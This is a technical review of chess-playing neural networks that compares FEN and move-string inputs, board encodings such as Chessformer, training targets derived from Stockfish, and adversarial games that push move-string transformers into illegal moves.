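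The variety of positions mattered even more than the details of the loss. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, so the network trained on each opening position only a few times. When they restored the natural frequencies, so that common openings recurred often, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Models trained on whole games can't easily avoid such repetition, because every game starts from the same position. This repetition could explain some of the gap in strength between move-string models and networks trained on shuffled positions.

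Ruoss and colleagues tested networks of different depths, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They describe accuracy as increasing with depth and levelling off at around 16 layers, but the four-layer result doesn't fit this and may come from a bad training run. Still, the gap between four and eight layers is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of puzzles. Judging a move apparently takes several successive steps of computation, although the scores alone don't show whether those steps resemble Stockfish's search.

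Monroe and colleagues object that this design treats the board as a line of tokens. The squares e4 and e5 touch on the board but are eight tokens apart in the FEN, and the corners a8 and h1 share a diagonal but are the first and last squares listed. Ruoss and colleagues report using a learned position encoding, which has no built-in preference for nearby tokens, although Monroe and colleagues describe it as a rotary encoding that weakens attention between distant tokens and so makes such squares harder to connect. The network still has to learn the board's geometry from data, and an encoding adapted to chess can help. In Monroe and colleagues' comparison of 4-million-parameter networks, such an encoding raised the share of puzzles solved by 3.2 percentage points over a plain one.

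### Evidence against memorization

A network trained on 530 million positions might do well by remembering them. Ruoss and colleagues checked how many test positions also occur in the training data. The overlap was 14.7% for positions from 1,000 games from the following month, mostly positions from the first few moves, and 1.33% for the starting positions of the puzzles.

The puzzle figure is more informative because, even if the largest network had solved every puzzle whose starting position it had seen, it would still have solved more than 95% of the others. It also had to find the correct move at each later step of the solution. Memory does not explain how it plays whole games either, since almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

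The overlap figures count only exact matches, so a puzzle counted as new can still share its tactical pattern with thousands of training positions, perhaps with one irrelevant pawn on a different square. The network must have learned something that carries over between such positions, but the figures don't measure how general it is. A stricter test removes a whole class of positions from training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, did this with ChessBench by deleting about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. Their network, trained to predict Stockfish's best move, still nearly always made legal moves in such positions.

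### Repeated positions and unfinished wins

The network cannot detect threefold repetition because its input, a FEN, does not record earlier positions. If it is winning and its highest-rated move has a predicted value of 90% but completes a threefold repetition, the move's true value is 50%, because the game can be drawn. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a separate program that checks the game's history and sets the value of any move that would complete the repetition to 50%. The network then avoids the draw when it has a better move and takes it when it is losing. The program checks only the next move, so the network may still enter a line in which the opponent can force the repetition later.

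The other defect appears when the network is far ahead. Every forced mate is labelled 100%, and the formula puts nearly every advantage of more than about 13 pawns in the same top bin. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore have the same training target. In a game against a human, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6 but gave check on d6 instead, which led to mate in five. The slower mate would have done no harm if the network had kept to the same plan, but it has no record of its previous choice and may choose a different winning line on the next move. It can keep switching between winning lines for many moves, and occasionally it draws or even loses a won game.

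Ruoss and colleagues solved this problem with Stockfish. If the network's five best moves all have predicted values above 99%, Stockfish checks that the position is won. The system then plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish ranks highest.

They attribute both defects to the missing game history, but the second, the failure to finish won games, has more to do with the training targets. If the targets distinguished a mate in three from a mate in five, a network could finish its games without any memory by choosing the shorter mate each time. Handling repetition does require the history, because no label attached to a FEN can be right for every game that leads to it.

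### What "without search" means here

Ruoss and colleagues first released the paper in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They gave it its current title that October, and the revised abstract includes the phrase "no explicit search".

The training targets come from search, and the system also compares every legal move before it plays one. Ye and colleagues note that such a system "can be seen as depth-one search", while Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call it a one-ply value lookup. These descriptions fit best when a network evaluates the position after each move, as the state-value version does. The action-value network reads the current position and the name of a move, but isn't given the resulting position.

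Stockfish's part in finishing games is a clearer exception, because the system that played on Lichess used Stockfish's search to convert some winning positions. Stockfish acts only when the network already evaluates the game as won, so the network reaches those positions without search. But Elo ratings depend on final results, and a draw from a winning position scores half a point less than a win. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the workarounds among its reasons for doubting the original title. According to an update to the post, Ruoss and colleagues replied that unpublished results showed the bot to be as good as they had described. The puzzle results seem unaffected, because Ruoss and colleagues introduced the workarounds for games against humans and bots.

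### MAV

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) presents the multi-action-value model (MAV), a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. MAV needs no outside program to list the legal moves or to finish won games. It learned only from data on games of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex.

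MAV's prompts begin with commands that specify the game, the inputs and the desired outputs. A chess prompt can give a position, with one token per square, and the move just played. MAV then outputs the new position, a list of legal moves with a value for each, and then the best move. If G is the function that turns a list of moves into a position, MAV learns the single step of computing G(m₁, …, mₜ) from G(m₁, …, mₜ₋₁) and mₜ. Chess-GPT has to recover the position from the entire game record, which is a much longer computation.

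The values are calculated from Stockfish's scores with the same formula, but are grouped into 64 bins. Schultz and colleagues put the moves in random order in the training examples. With a fixed alphabetical order, a model that skipped `a1a4` and wrote `a1a5` couldn't have added `a1a4` later.

On positions from Lichess puzzles, MAV's best move was legal 99.9% of the time. Its lists of legal moves were 99.9% correct and missed almost none, and its updated positions were almost always correct. On randomly generated boards that could hardly occur in a game, these figures were still 99.6% or higher. MAV combines Chess-GPT's knowledge of the rules with the evaluations of Ruoss and colleagues' action-value network, because its training targets include both.

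Schultz and colleagues compared scoring a move by the most likely value in its predicted distribution with scoring it by the mean. Suppose MAV gives one move a 70% chance of being worth 50% and a 30% chance of being worth 90%, and gives another a 100% chance of being worth 55%. The second move has the higher most likely value (55% to 50%), but the first has the higher mean (62% to 55%). Mean scoring gained about 50 Elo points in their tournament, probably because many moves in a balanced position share the same most likely value. With mean scoring, MAV was rated 1367 on the tournament's internal scale, about level with the network of Ruoss and colleagues at 1370. About 10% of the positions that MAV played occurred in its training data, and between moves 20 and 50 almost none did.

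MAV also learned to finish games. Its last output is the move that the engine would choose, even when several moves are winning, so Stockfish's tie-breaking was part of the training data and was no longer needed during play. MAV finishes games even though it still receives at most the current position and the one before it, which supports the view that the aimless play in won positions came mainly from the labels. When Schultz and colleagues trained a version on data that didn't include the quickest wins, it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions again, so they stopped its games once either side was 12 pawns ahead. Repetition should remain a problem for MAV, since two positions are not enough to detect a third occurrence.

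Schultz and colleagues then added search in two forms. In the first, MCTS calls MAV repeatedly, and MAV itself supplies the new positions, the legal moves and their values. This gained 68 Elo points with 100 simulations per move and 340 with 2,000. In the second, they fine-tuned MAV to write out a small search tree as text within a single call. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out the continuations of its three best moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Because a single call to a network can contain an explicit search, the number of calls does not reliably show whether a system searches.

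### Other networks trained on Stockfish's scores

The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues need enormous amounts of data partly because their input leaves so much to be learned. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a far smaller network on ChessBench. Its core is the wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons, whose connections stay fixed while the input and output layers are trained. With 232,912 trainable parameters and 10,000 games, it solved 59% of the puzzles, against 12.7% for the action-value transformer that Ye and colleagues trained on as many games. Yu and colleagues credit the biological wiring. A simpler explanation is the input, which represents the position as a graph in which squares are linked by possible moves, each marked as legal or not, as a capture or as a defence. A transformer that reads a FEN has to learn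 these relations. Yu and colleagues compared their network with transformers but reported no chess result for a randomly wired core, so how much the fly's wiring contributes is unknown.

The same paper casts doubt on an earlier comparison of architectures. Ruoss and colleagues' convolutional network solved only 17.3% of the puzzles, but they gave it the whole board as a single plane and did little tuning. Yu and colleagues used a separate plane for each kind of piece, as AlphaZero does, and their convolutional network with about 2 million parameters did better than a transformer of that size. The board encoding may thus have caused much of the earlier failure.

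Useful features also reduced the need for data in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), where language models wrote short programs that each turn a chess position into a number. At estimating Stockfish's score, predictors that used these numbers and trained on 200,000 positions compared well with a transformer trained on 250 times as many. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did badly when given the raw board instead.

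Ye and colleagues changed the training target by having their network, DiffuSearch, predict Stockfish's best move together with the next few positions and moves in Stockfish's predicted line. DiffuSearch starts with placeholders for this continuation and fills them in over 20 rounds, keeping the tokens with the highest predicted probability and revising the rest. Trained on 100,000 games, it solved 58.5% of the puzzles, compared with 24.3% for the action-value transformer.

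DiffuSearch benefited from predicting future moves only when it also predicted the positions they led to. When it predicted future moves alone, it matched Stockfish's best move 15.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a plain transformer that predicted just the next move. Predicting the positions as well raised the figure to 41.3%. An ordinary transformer that wrote out the same moves and positions from left to right reached only 27.4%, so the gain also depended on being able to revise the continuation as a whole.

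*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, a network that reads the same 77 tokens but turns each position into a vector instead of predicting its value. Training on 5 million ChessBench positions pulls two vectors together if Stockfish gives the positions nearly the same value and pushes them apart otherwise. Hamara and colleagues then subtracted the average vector of positions that Black is winning from the average of those that White is winning. SOLIS ranks moves by how far the resulting position lies along the direction this gives. It uses a small search, which examines at most 364 positions at a depth of five plies with three moves considered at each step.

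## How much playing strength does the input format account for?

Ruoss and colleagues played their searchless transformers, trained on ChessBench, against AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, in a comparison that several later papers use for their ratings. They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received each game as PGN text and was the only system that had to work out the position from the moves alone.

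| System | Input to the network | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchless transformer, 270M parameters | FEN | None | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN text | None | – | 1755 | 66.5% |
| AlphaZero, policy head | Board with earlier positions | None | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head | Board with earlier positions | None | 1992 | – | 82.0% |
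| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Board with earlier positions | MCTS | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head | Board with earlier positions | None | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | Board with earlier positions | None | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Board with earlier positions | MCTS | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Position and moves | Yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

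Ruoss and colleagues anchored the tournament ratings by setting the 270M transformer's to 2299, its Lichess rating against bots, which is why the two figures in the first row are equal. The tournament ratings are based on 400 games per pair of systems and have margins of 15 to 25 points. The Lichess ratings are based on far fewer games, with 37 for Leela's policy head and 44 for Leela with search. For Leela with search, the tournament and Lichess ratings differ by 238 points.

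The 270M transformer is rated 2895 against humans on Lichess, based on 174 games, and 2299 against bots. If both ratings were on one scale, a gap that large would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 97%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans often resign lost games, whereas bots play on and can benefit when the network fails to convert a winning position. Humans and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

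Ratings can even change between versions of a paper. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) quotes a rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy head from Ruoss and colleagues' paper, but the current version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper gives 1777.

### Why these ratings don't isolate the input

Against bots, GPT-3.5 was rated 544 points lower than the 270M transformer. Its PGN input could be one cause, but GPT-3.5 also learned from general text, while the transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Input format alone does not determine strength, since AlphaZero's policy head receives the board and still solved fewer puzzles than GPT-3.5 (56.1% against 66.5%).

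Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in input, training and search make it hard to compare the engines directly. But they rated AlphaZero and Leela both with and without search, keeping each network and its input the same, so those ratings isolate the effect of search. Going from the policy head alone to 400 search simulations raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. Each gain is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and the transformer.

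The paper labels the input of AlphaZero and Leela as PGN, but their networks receive the board. Comparing them with the 270M transformer therefore can't show how much playing strength a network loses when it has to reconstruct the position from moves.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their Leela network, T82, as convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks, but it was almost certainly a transformer. In discussing related work, they call a later Leela design "another transformer-based" architecture, and Matovic notes in *Lc0 Blog Post* that Leela has used transformers since 2022. T82's 15 blocks also match the 15 layers of Leela's later transformers, whereas the convolutional Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested has 40. In tournaments anchored to the same 270M transformer, T82's policy head rated 196 points above that convolutional network's. The Leela rows are therefore weak evidence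 of how well convolutional networks play.

### Training on PGN and on FEN

Junkin and Nathanson compared the two formats directly in October 2025. They trained one character-level transformer on PGN and another on FEN, using the design of the 50-million-parameter Chess-GPT. They also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama language model on FEN. The PGN model and Llama used a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, but the character-level FEN model had no mask. Each model played 1,000 games against each of 11 Stockfish levels, rated from 1320 to 2788. The PGN model played only as White.

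| Model | Input | Attention | Stockfish's best move chosen | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character model, 50M parameters | PGN | Causal | 40% | 2000 as White, 1301 overall |
| Pretrained Llama, 1.3B parameters | FEN and list of legal moves | Causal | 58% | 2630 |
| Character model, 50M parameters | FEN | Unmasked | Over 60% | 2680 |

All three models made legal moves nearly 100% of the time. Junkin and Nathanson put the gap between the two causal models at about 500 Elo points, although the ratings in their appendix differ by 630. They conclude that it is better to give a causal model the board than the moves, even though the mask hides part of the board from most tokens.

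No two of these models differ only in their input. The two character models also differ in their attention masks, and the two causal models differ in size, pretraining and prompt. Every comparison with the PGN model also involves different games.

The difference in training data is probably the most serious problem. The FEN models trained on positions from human games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. The PGN model trained on games in which Stockfish played White at full strength against engines rated from 1200 to 3100. It learned to predict the next move in each game, so for Black it learned to copy mostly weaker engines. Junkin and Nathanson report that it lost all its games as Black, which they attribute to the dataset. Taking moves as input would not in itself explain why a model played so much worse as one colour than the other.

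The test positions probably differed too, since each format had its own test data. Stockfish's choice may be easier to predict in one set than in the other, especially if one has more positions where several moves are equally good. Ruoss and colleagues trained a FEN network with only 9 million parameters on best moves from a million games, and it matched Stockfish's choice 56.7% of the time. Llama's 58% is close to that much smaller network's result from similar data, which suggests that the data and labels matter a good deal for this measure.

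PGN training also repeats common openings in game after game, which may account for part of the PGN model's weakness.

The causal mask affects the two formats differently. In a FEN, the token for a8 comes first, so the model processes it without information about any other square. Only tokens after the board can attend to all 64 squares. Llama's prompt lists the legal moves after the board, which provides many such tokens before the model has to answer. The small difference between Llama and the unmasked FEN model therefore doesn't show that the mask has little effect. Llama also had 26 times as many parameters and didn't need to work out the legal moves.

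The PGN model writes each move as several characters, while the unmasked FEN model outputs it as one token. Adding up the losses over a move's characters makes the two models' training losses comparable. In play, however, Junkin and Nathanson sampled moves at random from the models' probabilities, so the PGN model could pick a wrong character at any point in a move.

Each model had one training run of about three weeks, so the variation in results between runs is unknown. The other FEN model gives some reason for caution. This pretrained Pythia language model, with 140 million parameters, won games only against the six weakest Stockfish levels and lost heavily overall. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also made a large difference. Llama and Pythia both failed to learn from FEN strings when the tokenizer merged neighbouring pieces such as `pk` into one token, but learned once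 every character had its own token.

The identity of the strongest model is also unclear. The appendix attributes the FEN model in the rated games to Ruoss and colleagues, so it may not be the 50-million-parameter one. Junkin and Nathanson say it fell short of the published rating of 2895 because its training was shorter. But 2895 is a Lichess rating against humans, while their own ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, so there may be no shortfall.

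Overall, the experiment makes an advantage for FEN plausible but can't establish its size.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A clean experiment would use one set of games, with Stockfish labelling every position once, for both colours. One network would receive the moves that led to a position, and the other its FEN. Both would have the same architecture, number of parameters and attention mask, output each move as one token, and train on the same positions in the same shuffled order. They would face the same test positions and opponents, and training each network several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

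The two inputs can be similar in length. With one token per move, a move string reaches the 77 tokens of a padded FEN only after 77 plies, or about 39 moves by each side. If Stockfish labels each position without considering earlier ones, the history adds no information about the label. Any advantage for the FEN network would then come from not having to reconstruct the board from the moves, the function G. Comparison with a third network that receives earlier positions as well as the current one could show how much history contributes in actual games, where repetition matters.

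Accuracy at reconstructing the board suggests a gap of much less than 500 points, at least for large networks. Walker and Lyons's four-layer transformer reconstructed 99.86% of positions in human games entirely correctly. A player with that error rate, making 40 moves per game, would get the board wrong at least once in about 5% of its games. Even if it lost all of those games, its score against an otherwise equal opponent would fall only from 50% to about 47%, a drop of roughly 20 Elo points.

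This estimate omits the network capacity that reconstructing the board takes up, which Junkin and Nathanson emphasize and which probably matters most in small networks. A network trained only to choose moves may also reconstruct the board less accurately than Walker and Lyons's network did.

### Changing the prompt of a language model

Researchers can test the input format more easily in a general language model, because they only have to change the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and then chose a move, which earned a reward based on the chance of winning predicted by the 270M-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. Performance was about the same whether the prompt gave the position as FEN, the preceding moves as PGN,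 or both.

Unlike Junkin and Nathanson's PGN and FEN models, these models had the same training positions, rewards and architecture. But the result may reflect the models' weakness more than the formats, since a model that can barely use a board gains little from being given one. None of the models in the study solved more than about 30% of the puzzles. Before this training, they also failed every time at the basic task of writing the FEN that results from a given FEN and one to five legal moves.

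The prompts also listed the legal moves, and the models learned nothing useful without this list. In any format, such a list reveals a lot about the position. The algebraic notation that PGN uses also marks captures with `x`, checks with `+` and checkmates with `#`. One of the paper's example prompts lists `Qg7#`, so a model could solve that puzzle by picking the move marked `#`.

These markings may also help explain why both models learned much less from moves in UCI notation, which has no such symbols. Hwang and colleagues suggest instead that language models see algebraic notation more often in pretraining. Both explanations are plausible, and a test with the symbols removed from the algebraic moves could distinguish them. Language models can still learn chess from UCI notation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* used it throughout to train a 7-billion-parameter model that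 outperformed the larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess tests. In the study's preliminary tests, an ordinary FEN, a FEN with spaces between the characters and a board drawn in text gave similar results.

An experiment from October 2026 produced a much larger difference. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to a Leela transformer so that it could use Leela's activations while writing. An early version reached a rating of 1782. When they replaced Leela with a text list of every piece and its square, the language model lost every game, and the share of tactical puzzles in which its first move was not a serious mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

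The text described the position completely, so missing information can't explain the collapse. Leela's activations contain both the board and what a strong chess network has computed about it. Without them, the language model would have had to learn to do that computation itself. The language model also needed training to read the activations. A version that kept Leela but skipped a series of training questions about the board lost all its games too.

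### The same board in different encodings

Chessformer, the transformer design of Monroe and colleagues, shows how much strength can depend on the way a network represents a board it already has. In attention between its 64 square tokens, the score that determines how much square i draws on square j is

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the tokens for the two squares, d is their length, and Bᵢⱼ is a bias that reflects how the squares are related on the board. A plain encoding has no such bias and only adds a learned vector to each token to identify its square. A relative encoding learns one bias for each displacement, so every pair of squares two ranks up and one file across shares the same number.

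Chessformer instead computes the biases from the position, a method called Geometric Attention Bias. It compresses the 64 tokens into one short vector, which determines the mix of learned 64×64 templates for each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations). In one example, the bias for a rook on c1 favours squares a rook's move away, while the term qᵢ · kⱼ favours important pieces. Together they direct attention to a pinned knight on c5. The biases can also change during a game, as in one head that favours many kinds of piece movement in the opening and mainly king moves in the endgame.

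Monroe and colleagues tested the three encodings in networks of about 4 million parameters with the same training data. Relative biases gained 40 Elo points over the plain encoding and Geometric Attention Bias gained 83, where each rating has a margin of error of 18 points. The network with Geometric Attention Bias was 9% larger, but its size can't explain much of its lead, since a version with only 2.5 million parameters matched the plain network. Monroe and Chalmers found a similar pattern in 2024 with an encoding that learns separate vectors for every pair of squares. It predicted 1.8 percentage points more moves correctly than a plain encoding, a slightly larger gain than they got by doubling the size of the network.

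These experiments measure the effect of the encoding in small networks. Larger ones might learn the geometry of the board from data and benefit less. For networks of around 200 million parameters, Monroe and colleagues compared complete systems:

| Network | Parameters | Elo, policy head | Elo, evaluating each legal move | Puzzles solved, policy head | Puzzles solved, evaluating each legal move |
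|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela with Chessformer | 191M | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Leela with a convolutional network | 195M | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 270M | – | 2299 | – | 94.2% |

Chessformer is almost 300 Elo points stronger than the convolutional network, although both receive the board and are about the same size. Monroe and Chalmers suggest that such a gap may arise because convolutions combine information from nearby squares, while a bishop or rook can act across the whole board. Differences in training could also contribute. A gap of a few hundred points between a PGN model and a FEN model therefore doesn't by itself show that the input format is responsible.

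Chessformer also beat the 270M transformer by 167 points when both evaluated every legal move, and it needed about a third of the computation. Its encoding is only one possible reason, because it also learned from Leela's self-play games and received seven earlier positions. Its policy head alone was 75 points ahead with a single evaluation per move, but the error margins of 36 and 37 points make that lead less certain. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) had reported that the policy head of an earlier transformer, BT4, solved more puzzles than the 270M transformer did when it evaluated every move.

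Search reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. In matches of 2,000 games at three time controls, Leela with Chessformer was 105 to 112 Elo points stronger than Leela with the convolutional network. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also finished ahead of Stockfish in three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating it in the final of one.

### Moves and squares in predicting human play

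Maia-3, which uses the Chessformer design, and Allie, which reads move tokens, both learn from human games, so they allow another comparison of the two input formats. On positions from Allie's own test set, the 355-million-parameter Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves without search. Maia-3 reached 57.1% with 79 million parameters and 55.4% with only 5 million. Geometric Attention Bias accounts for little of this efficiency, because a network of similar size with a plain encoding still reached 54.7%.

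Monroe and colleagues argue that square tokens let a network divide its work, with each token handling its own square. Each token in a move-string model seems to reconstruct the entire board, which leaves less capacity for other computations. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Maia-3 and Allie also differ in training data and output design. Prediction accuracy may also understate the difference between the models, since weak players' moves are partly unpredictable for any model. Maia-3's advantage over the best earlier searchless model was greatest for very strong players, at up to 5 percentage points.

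If the argument is right, move strings are mainly a less efficient input than the board, and a larger network can make up for much of the disadvantage. The move-string model was only slightly less accurate overall, but it needed about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest of these Maia-3 networks.

### Searchless networks and language models in late 2026

The strongest published results still come from networks that receive the board. By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues' model, QUEEN, had reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2730. QUEEN writes an explanation and a line of future moves before playing, without using an outside search program. Starting from the early version described above, the team repeatedly had the model analyse the positions after its best candidate moves, combined these analyses into one explanation and trained the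 model on the result.

General language models have also improved considerably since GPT-3.5. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, both with high reasoning effort. They tested only three general models from the large AI companies, so one they didn't test may be stronger.

Each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 150 points on each rating. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol could therefore be chance, but QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is too large to be chance. QUEEN's rating rose unevenly during training, from 2539 to 2434 to 2559 in consecutive rounds, and some of this variation may come from the small number of games.

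Engines that search remain far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from a list based on games between engines.

These ratings use different scales, so they can't be combined into one ranking. QUEEN's 2697 is higher than the 2466 of Leela with Chessformer, but QUEEN gets its representation of the board from a similar Leela network, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that network stronger than QUEEN even without search.

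## How much does the training signal matter?

A few experiments keep the input fixed and change only the training signal. Ruoss and colleagues did this with networks that read a FEN, and Balogh and Jelasity did it with models that read moves.

### Three targets for the same positions

Ruoss and colleagues trained three versions of their 9-million-parameter transformer on positions from a million human games. The first learned to predict Stockfish's value for each legal move (action values). The second learned to predict a single value for each position (state values), and it plays by evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The third learned to predict only the move Stockfish rated highest (behavioural cloning). Each pair of versions then played 200 games.

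| Training signal | Training examples from a million games | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Relative Elo, equal games | Relative Elo, 40 million examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| State values | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best moves | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 29 legal moves, so it supplies about 29 action values but only one state value and one best move. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network lost its advantage over the state-value network, and its lead over the best-move network fell from 492 points to 252. (The best-move network is set to 0 in each column, and the margins of error are 22 to 31 points.) The extra training examples therefore explain all of the first advantage and about half of the second.

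The larger set of action values takes about 29 times as much engine time to produce as the state values. For the same number of examples, action values also cover fewer positions. If every legal move were included, 40 million action values would cover only about 1.4 million positions, compared with 40 million for the state values.

That leaves a gap of about 250 points between the networks trained on values and the one trained on best moves. Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason is that a best-move label contains less information. If a position has three moves worth 56%, 55% and 10%, the label identifies only the first. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives that move, so probability placed on the 55% move raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on the 10% move. The label would be the same if the moves were worth 90%, 20% and 10%. It also doesn't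 indicate who is winning. When several moves tie, Ruoss and colleagues pick one arbitrarily, so part of the label is noise.

They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. AlphaZero's policy head learns from a full distribution over moves.

Some of the gap may instead come from how the networks choose a move. The value networks run once for every legal move, about 30 times per turn, while the best-move network runs once. As a rough check, in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero scored 215 points higher when it evaluated every move with its value head than when it played its policy head's first choice, and Leela scored 126 points higher. The labels may therefore account for much less than 250 points.

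### Why the action-value network prefers illegal moves

The training signal has an even larger effect on legality. In ordinary test positions, the best-move network's top-ranked move is legal 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the action-value network. The figures are 100.0% and 0.0% in positions from an encyclopedia of openings, and 99.6% and 10.5% in puzzles.

The best-move network divides a total probability of 1 among all 1,968 moves. The correct move is always legal, so every training example lowers the probability of the illegal ones. The action-value network instead receives one move at a time and predicts its value. It is trained only on legal moves, so illegal moves never enter its loss.

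A random choice would be legal about 1.5% of the time, so 0.5% is worse than chance. This is probably because the highest of some 1,900 arbitrary values for illegal moves usually exceeds the highest of about 30 realistic values for legal ones. In puzzles, a legal move often wins outright and has a predicted value near 100%, which would explain the higher figure there.

The action-value network may still have information about how pieces move. To predict a move's value, it has to account for the opponent's possible replies, which depend on the rules. The test is informative only for networks whose loss covers illegal moves, including Chess-GPT and the best-move network.

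### Training a move-string model on the rules

A game record contains one legal move for each position. It doesn't distinguish the moves that were illegal from those that were merely bad. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a more explicit signal makes a move-string model follow the rules more reliably. They trained transformers with 86 million parameters on games written as square tokens, such as `e2` and `e4`, with four different objectives:

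- Next token: predict the next square in the game record.
- Legal-move distribution: give equal probability to every square with a piece that can move, and then to every square that the chosen piece can reach.
- Next token plus board: predict the next square, and also train a linear probe on the last layer, together with the model, to output the contents of all 64 squares.
- Legal-move distribution plus board: the same addition to the second objective.

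On White's first move, eight pawns and two knights can move, so the legal-move objective assigns 10% to each of the ten squares they stand on. After `e2`, it assigns 50% each to `e3` and `e4`. A model trained this way learns the rules but nothing about which moves are good.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, using each objective on six datasets. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three were 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting both players' moves.

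On new Lichess games, the legal-move objective cut the rate of illegal moves from 1.5 per thousand to 0.2 per thousand. With 10 million random games, it made no difference. This makes sense because the next move in a random game is a sample from the legal moves, so next-token prediction has almost the same target.

### Searching for games that cause an illegal move

A low error rate on ordinary games can hide failures in unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity therefore wrote programs that play White against the model and try to induce an error using only legal moves. One program calculates the total probability the model would give to illegal replies after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest total. The attack succeeds if the model's most likely output is an illegal move or a false signal that the game is over. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games against each model from openings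 in its training data. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Training games | Next token | Legal-move distribution | Next token plus board | Legal-move distribution plus board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 10 million random | 99.4 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 91.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
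| 8 million Stockfish | 64.4 | 98.5 | 66.1 | 99.0 |
| 16 million Lichess | 48.1 | 95.1 | 41.7 | 94.7 |

No model reliably withstood the attack. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games, but almost every attack on it succeeded.

The next-token models trained on millions of Stockfish or Lichess games look much more robust. Balogh and Jelasity think this is because these models concentrate their probability on a few strategically good moves, which keeps the game close to familiar positions. To test this, they began games with random legal moves instead of openings from the training data. A slightly simpler version of the attack, based only on the most probable illegal reply, had succeeded against the next-token Lichess model in just under 40% of games. Its success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60.

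The legal-move objective seems to do badly in the table, even though it reduced errors in ordinary Lichess games. Game length probably explains most of this. When White moved at random, games against the next-token Lichess model lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 132 against the legal-move version. A model that imitates human players can checkmate a random opponent quickly, but one that treats all legal moves alike takes longer to finish the game. Past the 150-move training limit, the models suddenly become very unreliable.

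A breakdown of the errors also supports this. Random play by White succeeded against the legal-move Lichess model in 91% of games, but the listed illegal moves and false endings add up to only 17%. For the next-token model, the corresponding figures are 11% and 7%. The breakdown apparently omits failures after move 150. If so, most of the difference between the two objectives would come from very long games.

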